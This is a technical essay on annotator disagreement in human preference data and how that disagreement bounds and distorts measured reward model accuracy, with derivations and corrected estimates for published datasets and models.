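A pool that splits 75 to 25 has a margin of 0.5, and a majority vote of three from that pool has a margin of 0.69, an 84 to 16 split. A single judgment with margin *x* and an independent vote of three with margin *x*₃ agree with probability (1 + *x x*₃)/2. With *u* = *x*², this equals 1/2 + *u*(3 − *u*)/4, the formula used earlier to convert *AlpacaFarm*'s rate.

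Subtracting the agreement rate between two single people gives the gain from taking three votes instead of one, which is the average of *u*(1 − *u*)/4. Pairs with *u* = 0 or 1 contribute nothing.

The rise from 72 to 77 percent that Stiennon and colleagues measured when three labelers voted can therefore serve as a test. If researchers count as further members of the same pool, the mean of *u* is 0.44 and the three cases predict the following:

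| How pairs differ | Majority of three agrees with a researcher | Flip rate of one label |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally hard | 78% | 17% |
| Smooth spread of splits | 75% | 21% |
| Every pair unanimous or evenly split | 72% | 28% |
| Measured by Stiennon and colleagues | 77% | |

The measured value lies between the first two rows. If 72 and 77 percent were exact, they would fix the means of both *u* and *u*², and the flip rate would have to be between 17.5 and 20 percent. It would be 20 percent if the pool split evenly on 19 percent of pairs and 87 to 13 on the rest. It would be 17.5 percent if the pool were unanimous on 13 percent of pairs and split 80 to 20 on the rest.

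The figures are approximate, though. The paper gives neither an error bar nor the number of pairs, and describes the sample only as the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons. Rounding alone could put the gain anywhere from 4 to 6 points.

The standard error of the gain can be estimated roughly from the pairs on which the three labelers split two to one, since the vote differs from its members only there. Such splits should happen on 42 percent of pairs. If the researcher sides with the majority on one of them, the vote does better than the average labeler by a third of a judgment, and otherwise it does worse by the same amount. The overall labeler–researcher rate of 73 ± 3 percent would imply about 220 pairs, which would give the gain a standard error of 1.4 points. The measured gain of 5 points would then be more than three standard errors from zero, which is enough to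 reject the unanimous-or-even case. A standard error of that size would still be too large to distinguish the equally hard case (6 points) from the smooth spread (3 points). With 50 pairs, the standard error would be 3 points, and even rejecting the unanimous-or-even case would be doubtful.

Excluding indifferent answers also removes many of the evenly split pairs, so the measured gain may be weak evidence about a dataset that forces a choice on every pair. I think the result is evidence against the highest flip rates for these summaries, but it doesn't measure the flip rate.

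A better test would compare single labels with majority votes of three on the same HREF pairs. It would need no new labels, because HREF already has four votes per pair. The standard error of the gain from voting would be about half a point, small enough to distinguish all three cases.

### Rates measured against a majority

Dubois and colleagues report a majority-based agreement rate of 66 percent, which would mean a 34 percent error rate if the majority were always right. The pairwise agreement range derived earlier, 62 to 66 percent, implies a flip rate between 26 percent (if every pair is equally hard) and 34 percent (if pairs are either unanimous or evenly split). A smooth spread of difficulty gives 63 percent agreement and a 28 percent flip rate. If every pair is equally hard, the majority of three contradicts the pool preference on 17 percent of pairs, so much of the apparent error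 comes from the reference vote. *AlpacaFarm*'s annotators had to pick a side, so dropped ties do not affect these figures. About 18 percent of the labels were "slightly better" choices, which Dubois and colleagues treated like any others.

The same paper allows a check on the formula because it adds a known amount of noise to simulated labels. The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of language models and prompts. One annotation differed from the majority of three others on 26 percent of pairs. The researchers then replaced half of the training labels with coin tosses, which flips 25 percent of all labels and halves every margin. Starting from 26 percent, the formula predicts a disagreement rate of 42 or 43 percent after this change, depending on how the pairs vary. The measured rate was 43 percent.

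The table applies the three cases to the collections with an available pairwise or majority-based agreement rate. The flip rates are calculated from the published agreement figures under each column's assumptions, and no paper reports them.

| Collection | Published rate | Flip rate, pairs equally hard | Flip rate, smooth spread | Flip rate, pairs unanimous or even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, training corpus | 72% pairwise | 17% | 21% | 28% |
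| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% pairwise | 16% | 20% | 27% |
| HREF | 67.0% with the majority of three others | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 66% with the majority of three others | 26% | 28% | 34% |

MultiPref reports only a weighted kappa, and its rough pairwise agreement range of 59 to 63 percent is consistent with flip rates from 24 to 41 percent. To narrow such a range, a team has to release at least four individual votes per pair, because two votes determine only the mean of *u* and a third adds nothing.

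### Mistakes that annotators share

The formulas treat two people's flips as independent on any given pair. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the general relation between agreement and error, which needs no such assumption:

$$A = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}$$

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *e*₁₂ is the probability that both are wrong on the same item. Their paper is about computer classifiers, but the relation holds for people too. Two annotators who are each wrong on 25 percent of pairs agree 62.5 percent of the time if their errors are independent and 100 percent of the time if they always make the same errors.

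Annotators' errors coincide partly because some pairs are hard, and the range from (1 − √(2*A* − 1))/2 to 1 − *A* already allows for this. On any pair, at most half of the pool contradicts the pool preference, so when one annotator flips, a second also flips with probability at most one half. This limits how far shared flips can raise agreement.

That limit disappears when the reference lies outside the pool, such as factual accuracy or the researchers' intended standard. A taste that annotators share raises their agreement even where it favors the worse response. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm*, for example, preferred the longer response 62 percent of the time and the one containing a list 69 percent of the time.

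Suppose that two annotators agree 73 percent of the time, that every pair is equally hard, and that the annotator pool prefers the worse response on 10 percent of pairs. Each label then has a 16 percent chance of contradicting the pool's preference and a 23 percent chance of favoring the worse response (0.9 × 16.1 + 0.1 × 83.9). The agreement rate would still be 73 percent if the pool preferred the better response on every pair.

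More votes do not help with this kind of error either. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certainly right as the number of voters grows, if each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* notes that the independence assumption often fails in practice. In the example, a vote of a thousand annotators would still favor the worse response on 10 percent of pairs. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for checking whether a classifier's stated probabilities are accurate: neither averaging annotations nor taking a majority vote removes the bias in general. That result even assumes that each annotator's error rate is constant, which excludes errors that become more common on close calls.

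### Annotators who are not equally reliable

If two annotators have different flip rates and every pair is equally hard, the relation becomes

$$2A - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2)$$

An agreement rate of 73 percent fits two people who each flip 16 percent of the time, but it also fits one who flips 5 percent and another who flips 24 percent. Averaged over many randomly matched annotators from a large pool, the product on the right becomes the square of the average of 1 − 2*e*, so the simple formula still gives the correct average flip rate even when some annotators are much better than others. The average has to weight annotators by their share of the labels. In Anthropic's early data, a few workers produced most of the labels from Mechanical Turk, so their flip rates affect the average far more than everyone else's.

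Differences in flip rates matter most when an agreement rate compares two separate groups. Anthropic's 63 percent is the agreement rate between crowdworkers and researchers. If they are treated as one pool, the formula gives a flip rate of 24.5 percent for both. If the researchers flipped only 16 percent of the time, as 73 percent agreement among themselves would imply, the crowdworkers' flip rate would have to be 31 percent. Both calculations assume that the two groups share a pool preference.

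With three annotators, Platanios and colleagues show that the three agreement rates determine each person's error rate, as long as errors are independent and everyone does better than chance. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of pairs, 1 and 3 on 70 percent, and 2 and 3 on 65 percent. Then

$$1 - 2e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2 \times 0.74 - 1)(2 \times 0.70 - 1)}{2 \times 0.65 - 1}} = 0.8$$

Annotator 1 therefore flips the label 10 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives 20 and 25 percent for the other two. When some pairs are harder than others, all three estimates are too low, for the same reason that 16 percent was a lower limit on the error rate at 73 percent agreement.

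Some statistical models estimate annotator skill and item difficulty together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces them to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which jointly infers the true labels and each annotator's reliability. A 2009 extension called GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty. Both methods need several labels per item and a record of who gave each one, which most preference datasets lack.

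Even with those records, shared mistakes remain a problem. Three annotators who may err together have seven unknown error rates (one for each person, one for each pair and one for all three), but only four agreement rates to determine them. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. On two collections of classifiers, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. Preference annotators who share a liking for long answers would be a harder case, because the agreement this produces would tend to raise their estimated accuracy.

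## Does agreement between people limit reward model accuracy?

A reward model's accuracy on human labels is limited by the accuracy ceiling (*C*), the highest share of single human labels that any model could predict correctly. This ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree, though researchers often treat the agreement rate as the limit. If annotators agree on 66 percent of pairs, a reward model that matches 66 percent of the labels may therefore still have room to improve.

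### Where the claim comes from

The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) is that agreement between annotators limits classifier performance. Mozetič and colleagues studied more than 1.6 million tweets that 83 native speakers of 13 languages had labeled negative, neutral or positive, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure both annotator agreement and classifier performance. On Polish tweets, their classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 labels, at an alpha of 0.536, compared with 0.571 between annotators. They concluded that once a classifier gets this close to annotator agreement, further labels are not worth paying for unless a new topic appears.

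Some of Mozetič and colleagues' results contradict the hypothesis. On Bulgarian tweets the classifier reached an alpha of 0.378 and the annotators 0.367, and on German tweets the classifier beat the annotators' 0.344 from the start. Mozetič and colleagues consider an alpha below 0.4 too low to show how difficult a task is. That explanation fits German, where two people labeled over 90 percent of the tweets and one was much less consistent than the other. But the 0.4 cutoff excludes both languages in which the classifier's alpha exceeded the annotators'. It also doesn't cover Polish and Slovenian, where the classifier passed the annotators on F1 score (an average of precision and recall).

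Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that human agreement limits machine performance. They found six papers that make the claim, none of which cites a source. A professional literature search service found no source either. One of the six papers treats agreement as an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier", while another says only that it limits how well people can measure a system's performance. The second version is easier to defend, because inconsistent labels make it harder to tell two good models apart.

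### Why a model can beat the agreement rate

A reward model can pick the more popular response every time, and a randomly chosen person cannot. Take a pair on which a share *m* of the annotator pool prefers the more popular response, so that *m* is at least one half. A model that picks this response matches a random annotator with probability *m*. A second annotator matches the first with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². The model's advantage is

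$$m - \left[m^2 + (1-m)^2\right] = (2m-1)(1-m)$$

A reward model that always predicts the majority preference matches individual labels at least as often as two people agree with each other. The two rates are equal when the pool is unanimous or evenly split. The gap is largest at a 75 to 25 split, where two people agree 62.5 percent of the time and the model matches 75 percent of labels.

A model that sees only the prompt and the two responses cannot do better than *m*, because its answer cannot depend on who judges the pair. The ceiling *C* is therefore the average of *m* over all pairs. Since the advantage is not negative on any pair, *C* is at least *A*.

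The ceiling is also 100 percent minus the flip rate, so the earlier lower limit on the flip rate gives an upper limit on *C*. Together,

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The table shows both extremes and a middle case, the Beta distribution of difficulty. All values in the table are calculated from the agreement rate, and no paper reports them.

| Pairwise agreement | Ceiling, pairs unanimous or even | Ceiling, smooth spread | Ceiling, pairs equally hard |
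|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 72% | 75.5% |
| 66% | 66% | 74% | 78% |
| 73% | 73% | 80% | 84% |

The popular claim can be most wrong when *A* is 62.5 percent, where the gap between *C* and *A* can reach 12.5 points. Most general-purpose preference datasets have agreement close to that value, in the low to mid-60s.

A reward model could be more accurate still if its input identified the judge, because some differences between people are stable. Suppose two people agree on 66 percent of pairs, and three-quarters of their disagreement comes from people changing their own answers, as in the repeated language tasks described earlier. Each person would then repeat their own choice 74.5 percent of the time. Applying the same limits to each person separately gives an accuracy ceiling between 74.5 and 85 percent for a model with full information about each person's stable preferences.

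### Published systems and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above the annotators' agreement rate on the same task. The tasks ranged from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies in recordings of trials. The systems' median score was 0.836, and the median agreement rate was 0.75.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the papers compared a system's F1 score with the annotators' kappa, but kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not. If two people agree on 75 percent of evenly balanced yes-or-no labels, their kappa is 0.5. A system that matches 70 percent of the labels has an F1 of about 0.7, so it appears to beat the annotators even though it agrees with them less often than they agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison for tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement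 is close to zero, but chance agreement is not close to zero in lie detection.

They also argue that the 20 results are not random noise, because scores and agreement rates are strongly correlated (0.81). But choosing only systems that beat the agreement rate would itself produce some correlation, since only a high score can beat a high rate. Among all the systems they compared, the median system scored 0.14 below the agreement rate.

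Simulations avoid the mismatch between measures. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who gave yes-or-no labels to items described by a single number *x*. Each annotator independently said yes with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. They then fitted a logistic regression to the training labels and scored the annotators and the model with the same measures. They repeated this 100 times.

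On average, the two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16 (F1 0.58), and the model agreed with each of them at a kappa of about 0.35 (F1 0.67). The formulas predict nearly the same values. With *x* drawn from a standard normal distribution, two such annotators should agree on 59 percent of items (a kappa of 0.17), and no model could match more than 67 percent of their labels (a kappa of 0.35). So the regression was practically at the ceiling after training on 1,000 items with one noisy label each.

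A second experiment made the setting more realistic in four ways:

- The annotators had different thresholds for saying yes.
- They could be more consistent, with kappas up to 0.6 or 0.7.
- In some runs their labels also depended on a variable that the model could not see.
- In some runs the model did not choose the likelier label every time, and chose at random according to its predicted probabilities.

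Richie and colleagues ran 400 simulations for each of 54 combinations of these settings, and the model beat the annotators' agreement rate in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its advantage was larger when the annotators differed, because it learned a threshold between theirs that was closer to each annotator's threshold than those were to each other.

The annotators agreed more often in the other eight combinations. All eight involved the hidden variable, and in seven of them the model also chose at random. Random choice removes the model's main advantage. Even if a model reproduced people's probabilities perfectly, sampling an answer would make it match a person only as often as another person does, so its accuracy would be *A*.

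### When the claim is nearly right

The rate at which two people agree is close to the true ceiling on reward model accuracy when most pairs are either unanimous or evenly split, because a model can do no better than chance on an evenly split pair. The gain from letting three labelers vote suggests that most of the Reddit summary pairs are not of these two kinds. The agreement rate and the ceiling are also close when agreement is very high. At 95 percent agreement, the ceiling is at most 97.4 percent.

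In practice, the claim often looks right because the model is weak. The Polish classifier plateaued just below the annotators' agreement, possibly because Mozetič and colleagues used support vector machines, which are much simpler than current language models. The agreement rate is a useful reference point for such a model, but reaching it is not a reason to stop collecting data.

### Different targets have different ceilings

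The ceiling in the table applies when the right answer is one person's label. If the right answer is instead the majority vote of several people, the ceiling can be higher, because a vote contradicts the pool preference less often than a single label does. With a smooth spread of difficulty, the ceiling against a majority of three is 78 percent at 63 percent agreement, 81 percent at 66 percent and 86 percent at 73 percent. If every pair is equally hard, the ceilings at those agreement rates are 85, 88 and 93 percent. If pairs are only unanimous or evenly split, voting doesn't raise the ceiling.

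Ratings on a scale show the same effect. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports how 80 people rated the fluency of second-language speech. A single rater's reliability was 0.37, roughly the correlation between two raters' scores. One rater's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of all 80, while a perfect model's scores could reach 0.99.

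A model can predict a group's combined answer better than one of its members does, so the correlation between one person and that answer, even if known exactly, does not limit how well a model can do. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) treats this correlation as an upper bound for language models that act as judges, but notes that models may exceed it because it is only an estimate.

Experiments with artificial preferences usually measure a reward model's accuracy against the gold reward, the scoring model that stands in for true human preference. The gold reward always ranks the same two responses the same way, so the maximum possible accuracy is 100 percent however noisy the training labels are. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues in which 33.6 percent of labels favored the lower-scored response, a reward model that recovered the gold scores exactly would match only 66.4 percent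 of the labels but would agree with the gold reward on every pair.

Noise makes the gold reward harder to learn from a limited number of labels, but it need not change the performance achievable with unlimited data. Aouad and colleagues prove limits on how well a model can perform when developers optimize it against a learned reward. With a finite budget, the limit under Bradley–Terry noise depends on the size of the noise relative to the variation in gold rewards. As the dataset and the optimization budget grow, noisy and noise-free labels lead to the same limit.

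Consistent labels can also be wrong about the gold reward. *ABC-Align* includes a "teacher" that labels pairs using a biased version of the gold reward, without random noise. The teacher would agree with itself 100 percent of the time if it labeled the pairs again, but a model that matched all of its labels could still rank some pairs differently from the gold reward.

With human data, the closest equivalent of a gold reward is a correct answer that nobody has observed. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses the agreement rate between people, *A*, to derive an upper bound on how often they match that answer. If annotators are each correct with probability *a*, and one being correct does not make another less likely to be correct, then two of them agree at least *a*² of the time. Their accuracy is therefore at most √*A*, which is about 85 percent at 73 percent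 agreement. This limit applies only to people, and a model may exceed it.

Xu and colleagues then estimate a minimum for a model's accuracy from its agreement with the annotators' combined label. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average annotator's accuracy was at most about 88 percent, and the best model matched 91.9 percent of the combined labels. They concluded with over 99.9 percent confidence that the model was more accurate than the average annotator.

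That conclusion assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. A reward model trained on human preferences could easily fail this condition. If the annotators favor long responses, the model learns to favor them too and will tend to repeat the majority's mistakes. The method therefore needs some independently verified answers to show that a reward model judges quality better than people do. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few.

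### Test sets that keep only clear pairs

Some test sets keep only the pairs on which several annotators agreed, and their accuracy ceiling is close to 100 percent. Suppose that every split of opinion in the annotator pool is equally common. Two annotators then agree 66.7 percent of the time, and the ceiling against single labels is 75 percent. If a team keeps only the pairs with three unanimous votes, half of the pairs remain, and a model that always picks the more popular response matches the unanimous verdict on 94 percent of them. With five unanimous votes, a third of the pairs remain and the ceiling is 98 percent.

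Filtering for unanimous votes raises the maximum accuracy because it removes most pairs close to an even split and because unanimous votes seldom contradict the pool's majority preference. On a pair that splits the pool 80 to 20, three annotators who all agree will favor the less popular response in only about 1 in 65 cases.

A model can therefore score high on a filtered test set and still be much less accurate on ordinary labels. In the example with three unanimous votes, a new annotator would agree with the best possible model on only 81 percent of the remaining pairs.

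### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

If a team knew what share of the pool preferred each response, it could average the larger share over all pairs to get the ceiling on reward model accuracy. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes the equivalent calculation for the lowest possible error rate, known as the Bayes error. With only a few votes per pair, using the winning response's share of the votes instead overestimates the ceiling, because chance alone produces lopsided votes. If every split of the pool is equally common, the true ceiling is 75 percent, but the average winning share is 83 percent with three votes per pair, 80 percent with five and 75.5 percent with fifty.

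In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that this estimate never understates the ceiling on average, and they bound how far it can overstate the ceiling. Adding votes shrinks the error quickly on items with a clear majority and slowly on items that are nearly even. For a set of easy images with about 50 labels each, they show that the overstatement is below 0.3 points. With four votes per pair, their general bound allows an error of up to 63 points, which is too loose to be useful. If at least 75% of the pool agreed on every pair, the bound would be about 9 points.

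Ushio and colleagues also show that replacing the votes with a model's predicted probabilities is risky, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. On preference pairs whose sides are shuffled, a model that always answers "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would imply a ceiling of 50 percent. A calibrated model's predictions can understate the ceiling but not overstate it, because the model averages over differences between pairs that it does not capture. Ushio and colleagues correct distorted probabilities with isotonic calibration, which works if the probabilities put the items in the right order.

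Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studies datasets with only a few labels per item, mainly GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with about 3.4 emotion labels each. The paper uses Fano's inequality to convert the uncertainty in people's answers (their entropy) into a minimum error rate for any predictor. This minimum is lower than the true one when there are several possible labels, but it is exact for each item when there are only two, as in a forced choice between responses. For example, a pair that splits people 80 to 20 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, which gives a minimum error of 20 percent. On preference pairs, Fano's inequality therefore gives the same accuracy limit as averaging the larger share across pairs.

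Inoshita's correction for small samples is more useful for preference data. Observed votes understate uncertainty, so the method estimates from the whole dataset how often items are near-unanimous or divided, and uses this to adjust the estimate for each item. It reports the result between a low estimate taken directly from the votes and a high one from a standard Bayesian method. With emotions grouped into seven classes, the minimum achievable error is 26 percent by the low estimate and 39 percent by the high one. The tested classifier's error was 38.8 percent, so it had about 13 points of room to improve by the low estimate and none by the high one. Once Inoshita also allowed for annotators' mistakes, the only conclusion that held under every estimate was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

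Inoshita estimates how often each annotator answers carelessly and removes that part of the disagreement. The resulting ceiling on accuracy, however, applies to the labels that careful annotators would have given. The ceiling is lower for a reward model tested on the labels people actually gave, because those include careless answers.

### What preference data would have to include

For the graphic-design dataset *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared the same pairs of generated images. They were unanimous on 17.3 percent of pairs, split four to one on 36.1 percent and three to two on 46.6 percent. Zhu and colleagues derive a "natural upper bound" of 74.1 percent for models, which they describe as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four. But their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, so it would give 69 percent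 even for five people tossing coins. (The paper gives 62.5 percent for random raters, which is the probability of a three-to-two split.) Leaving out that vote and counting ties as half gives 60 percent, about the same as the 61.1 percent accuracy of the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained.

The same votes allow a better estimate of the ceiling on reward model accuracy. Two designers agreed on 57.6 percent of pairs, which alone puts the ceiling against a single designer's label between 58 and 70 percent. The vote splits also show how much difficulty varies across pairs, which narrows the range to 63 to 68.5 percent, before allowing for sampling error. Against the majority vote of five designers, the ceiling is between 70 and 81 percent.

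The same calculation would work on HREF, which has four votes per pair. On MultiPref, the result would describe a mix of experts and crowdworkers. A team would first have to decide how to treat ties, since dropping them would raise the estimated ceiling.

Inoshita's full method requires annotator identities to distinguish careless annotators from difficult items. It also divides each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the model, because otherwise the same chance variation in the votes would affect both. With four votes per pair, each group has only two. The votes must also be unfiltered. A team that discards dissenting labels, as Nvidia did for its published preferences, would find a ceiling close to 100 percent even if its annotators had originally disagreed.

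## How close do trained reward models come to the limit?

Most published reward models match 60 to 75 percent of unfiltered human labels, about the rate at which two people agree. Because the accuracy ceiling usually lies above the agreement rate, a score in this range is not enough to tell whether a model has learned nearly everything it can from the labels or would still improve substantially with more data or a larger network.

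### Anthropic's reward model on three test sets

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three stages, each with better responses than the last. In the first stage, the responses came from a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to imitate its own behavior under an assistant-style prompt. In the second, an early reward model picked the best of several samples from that model, most often 16. In the third, crowdworkers compared responses from models tuned with reinforcement learning. A single reward model trained on data from all three stages matched 74 percent of the held-out labels from the first stage, 70 percent from the second and 67 percent from the third.

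Bai and colleagues conclude that responses become harder to tell apart as they improve. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy also fell as the threshold rose. They suggest that judging sophisticated responses may take a more capable model, that the training data contain few responses of such quality, and that two high-scoring responses tend to be close to each other. Only the third reason lowers the limit on accuracy, because people disagree about close pairs. The other two are shortcomings of the model. A shortage of data is plausible, since only 22,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons came from the last stage.

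On the roughly 320 test comparisons that the researchers also labeled, the largest reward model agreed more often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it was trained to predict, than with the researchers. It agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, whose rate was about 63 percent. The researchers' own inconsistency lowers both rates, so the model predicted their choices about as well as a crowdworker did. With only 320 comparisons, the small difference does not show that the model was better.

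A further test suggests that the model had learned more than its score on noisy labels indicates. Anthropic's researchers had earlier written comparisons that each had an intended right answer, and the reward model chose that answer 86 percent of the time. Google's Pathways team had reported an average human score of 75 percent on the same set. These pairs are probably easier than ordinary ones, because their writers had a specific difference in mind. In its three most confident mistakes, the model preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking, so the model may have learned this preference from their labels.

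### Correcting a measured score

To estimate how often a reward model picks the pool preference, one has to remove the effect of flipped labels from its measured accuracy. Suppose that every label has the same flip rate *e*, and that the model picks the pool preference on a share *t* of pairs. On those pairs it matches the label unless the label is a flip. On the remaining pairs it matches the label only when the label is a flip. Its measured accuracy *m* is therefore

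$$m = t(1-e) + (1-t)e = e + t(1-2e), \qquad t = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

With a flip rate of 16 percent, a model with a measured accuracy of 72 percent picks the pool preference on about 82 percent of pairs (*t* = 0.56 / 0.68). Out of 1,000 pairs, that is about 820. The model matches the label on about 689 of those and on about 29 of the other 180, for a total of 718, or about 72 percent.

| Measured accuracy | Flip rate 16% | Flip rate 22% | Flip rate 25% |
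|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 77% | 80% |
| 70% | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| 72% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| 75% | 87% | 95% | 100% |

The correction also magnifies errors. A one-point error in measured accuracy becomes 1.5 points at a flip rate of 16 percent and 2 points at 25 percent.

InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4 percent of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, almost exactly the rate at which those labelers agreed with each other. The models could match that rate and still be below the limit, because the labelers' own choices were noisy. Corrected for the labelers' flip rate of 16.4 percent, the models' accuracy at predicting the pool preference is 83 percent. On labelers whose choices the models had never seen, the measured 69.6 percent corrects to 79 percent. The second estimate is better because some of the 72.4 percent may come from learning the habits of particular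 labelers. If every pair was equally hard, the models' measured accuracy on new labelers was about 14 points short of the 83.6 percent ceiling.

Stiennon and colleagues' largest reward model for summarization, with 6.7 billion parameters, only began to approach the accuracy of a single human. Doubling the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. Because accuracy was still rising, it had not yet reached a limit set by the labels.

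The correction also shows why Anthropic's three accuracies are not enough to determine what caused the decline. Suppose two people would agree on 66 percent of the first-stage pairs, the estimate derived earlier from the student annotators with forced choices. The flip rate is then 21.7 percent, and 74 percent measured accuracy means that the model picked the pool preference on 92 percent of pairs. If agreement stayed at 66 percent in the last stage, the model's corrected accuracy fell to 80 percent. If agreement fell to 58 percent, the corrected accuracy stayed at 92 percent and the whole decline came from noisier labels. Nobody has published agreement rates for each stage.

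### When noise depends on the pair

A flip rate that varies from pair to pair changes the result, because a reward model loses little by missing the pool preference on a close pair. On a pair that divides people 55 to 45, choosing the less popular response lowers the expected match rate by only 10 points. On a pair that divides them 95 to 5, it costs 90 points. With the margin defined as before (0.1 and 0.9 in these two cases), the model's shortfall from the accuracy ceiling *C* is

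$$C - m = (1-t) \times \text{average margin of the pairs it gets wrong}$$

The table applies this to a measured accuracy of 72 percent on data with 73 percent pairwise agreement. "Smooth spread" again means the Beta distribution of difficulty, and we calculated all of the values ourselves.

| How pairs differ and where the model errs | Ceiling | Shortfall | Share of pairs on which it picks the pool preference |
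|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally hard | 84% | 12 points | 82% |
| Smooth spread, errors equally common on close and clear pairs | 80% | 8 points | 86% |
| Smooth spread, model guesses on the closest half and is right on the rest | 80% | 8 points | 75% |
| Pairs unanimous or evenly split | 73% | 1 point | 98% of the unanimous pairs |

Pair-dependent noise can therefore move the corrected accuracy up or down. The direction depends on where the model makes its mistakes, which an agreement rate doesn't measure. Models usually err more on close pairs than on clear ones, so real cases should fall between the two smooth-spread rows. The shortfall is more useful than the corrected accuracy, because the models in both rows could gain at most 8 points even though one picks the pool preference much more often than the other.

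A corrected accuracy above 100 percent means the assumed flip rate is too high for the data. *DualEval* (2026), which presents a method for ranking language models, compares two reward models with human votes, excluding ties. On 120 math prompts, the better reward model matched 87.5 percent of the votes. A flip rate of 16 percent would give it a corrected accuracy of 105 percent, so the flip rate on these pairs must have been lower. That is plausible for math, where one answer is often simply wrong.

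### Arena votes

The largest public test on unfiltered votes comes from Chatbot Arena. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors for the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They used responses from 20 popular, strong models, most already tuned on human preferences, because they expected these responses to be harder for reward models to tell apart. They excluded tie votes when computing accuracy.

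Frick and colleagues chose a large sample partly to reduce the effect of noise in individual labels. The large sample makes the accuracy estimate precise to within about half a percentage point, but it doesn't raise the ceiling, because each label is still one person's vote. A model that always picked the response the pool prefers would score the same on average with 100 votes as with 16,000.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scored their own reward models and earlier ones on PPE and two curated benchmarks, RewardBench and its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2. In RewardBench 2, a model must pick the best of several responses. Parameter counts are in billions (B).

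| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Arena votes (PPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, 8B | 89.0% | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 86.7% | 64.9% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2% | 61.3% | 65.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 90.3% | 68.3% | 67.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 93.4% | 75.5% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (based on Qwen3) | 93.7% | 78.2% | 70.6% |

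None of the open reward models that Liu and colleagues compared with their own Skywork models scored above 64.2 percent on the arena votes. The labels allow higher accuracy, since the smallest Skywork model, with less than a hundredth of the parameters of INF-ORM, reached 65.3 percent, and GPT-4o did better still. The earlier models were probably limited by their training data. Liu and colleagues note that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar data. For the Skywork models, they filtered 40 million preference pairs down to 26 million, using people to verify a small set of labels and language models to extend those judgments to the rest.

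Accuracy on the arena votes also rose with the size of the Skywork models, by about 1.5 points per doubling from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and by 1.1 points from 4 to 8 billion. The last gain is only about 0.4 points smaller, which is too little to suggest that accuracy is nearing a ceiling.

Small models trained on public multi-annotator data do much worse. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on 8,000 to 40,000 pairs from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 or PersonalLLM. These models matched 56 to 63 percent of the PPE votes. Those scores are not comparable with the agreement rates of MultiPref or HelpSteer, because the test votes came from different people judging different responses.

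The choice of training labels also affected accuracy. Using MultiPref, Fang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, and it matched 59.3 percent of arena votes. When they trained it on the majority's choice alone, it matched 57.1 percent. On RewardBench, the model scored higher with majority labels (75.9 percent) than with annotator shares (71.7 percent).

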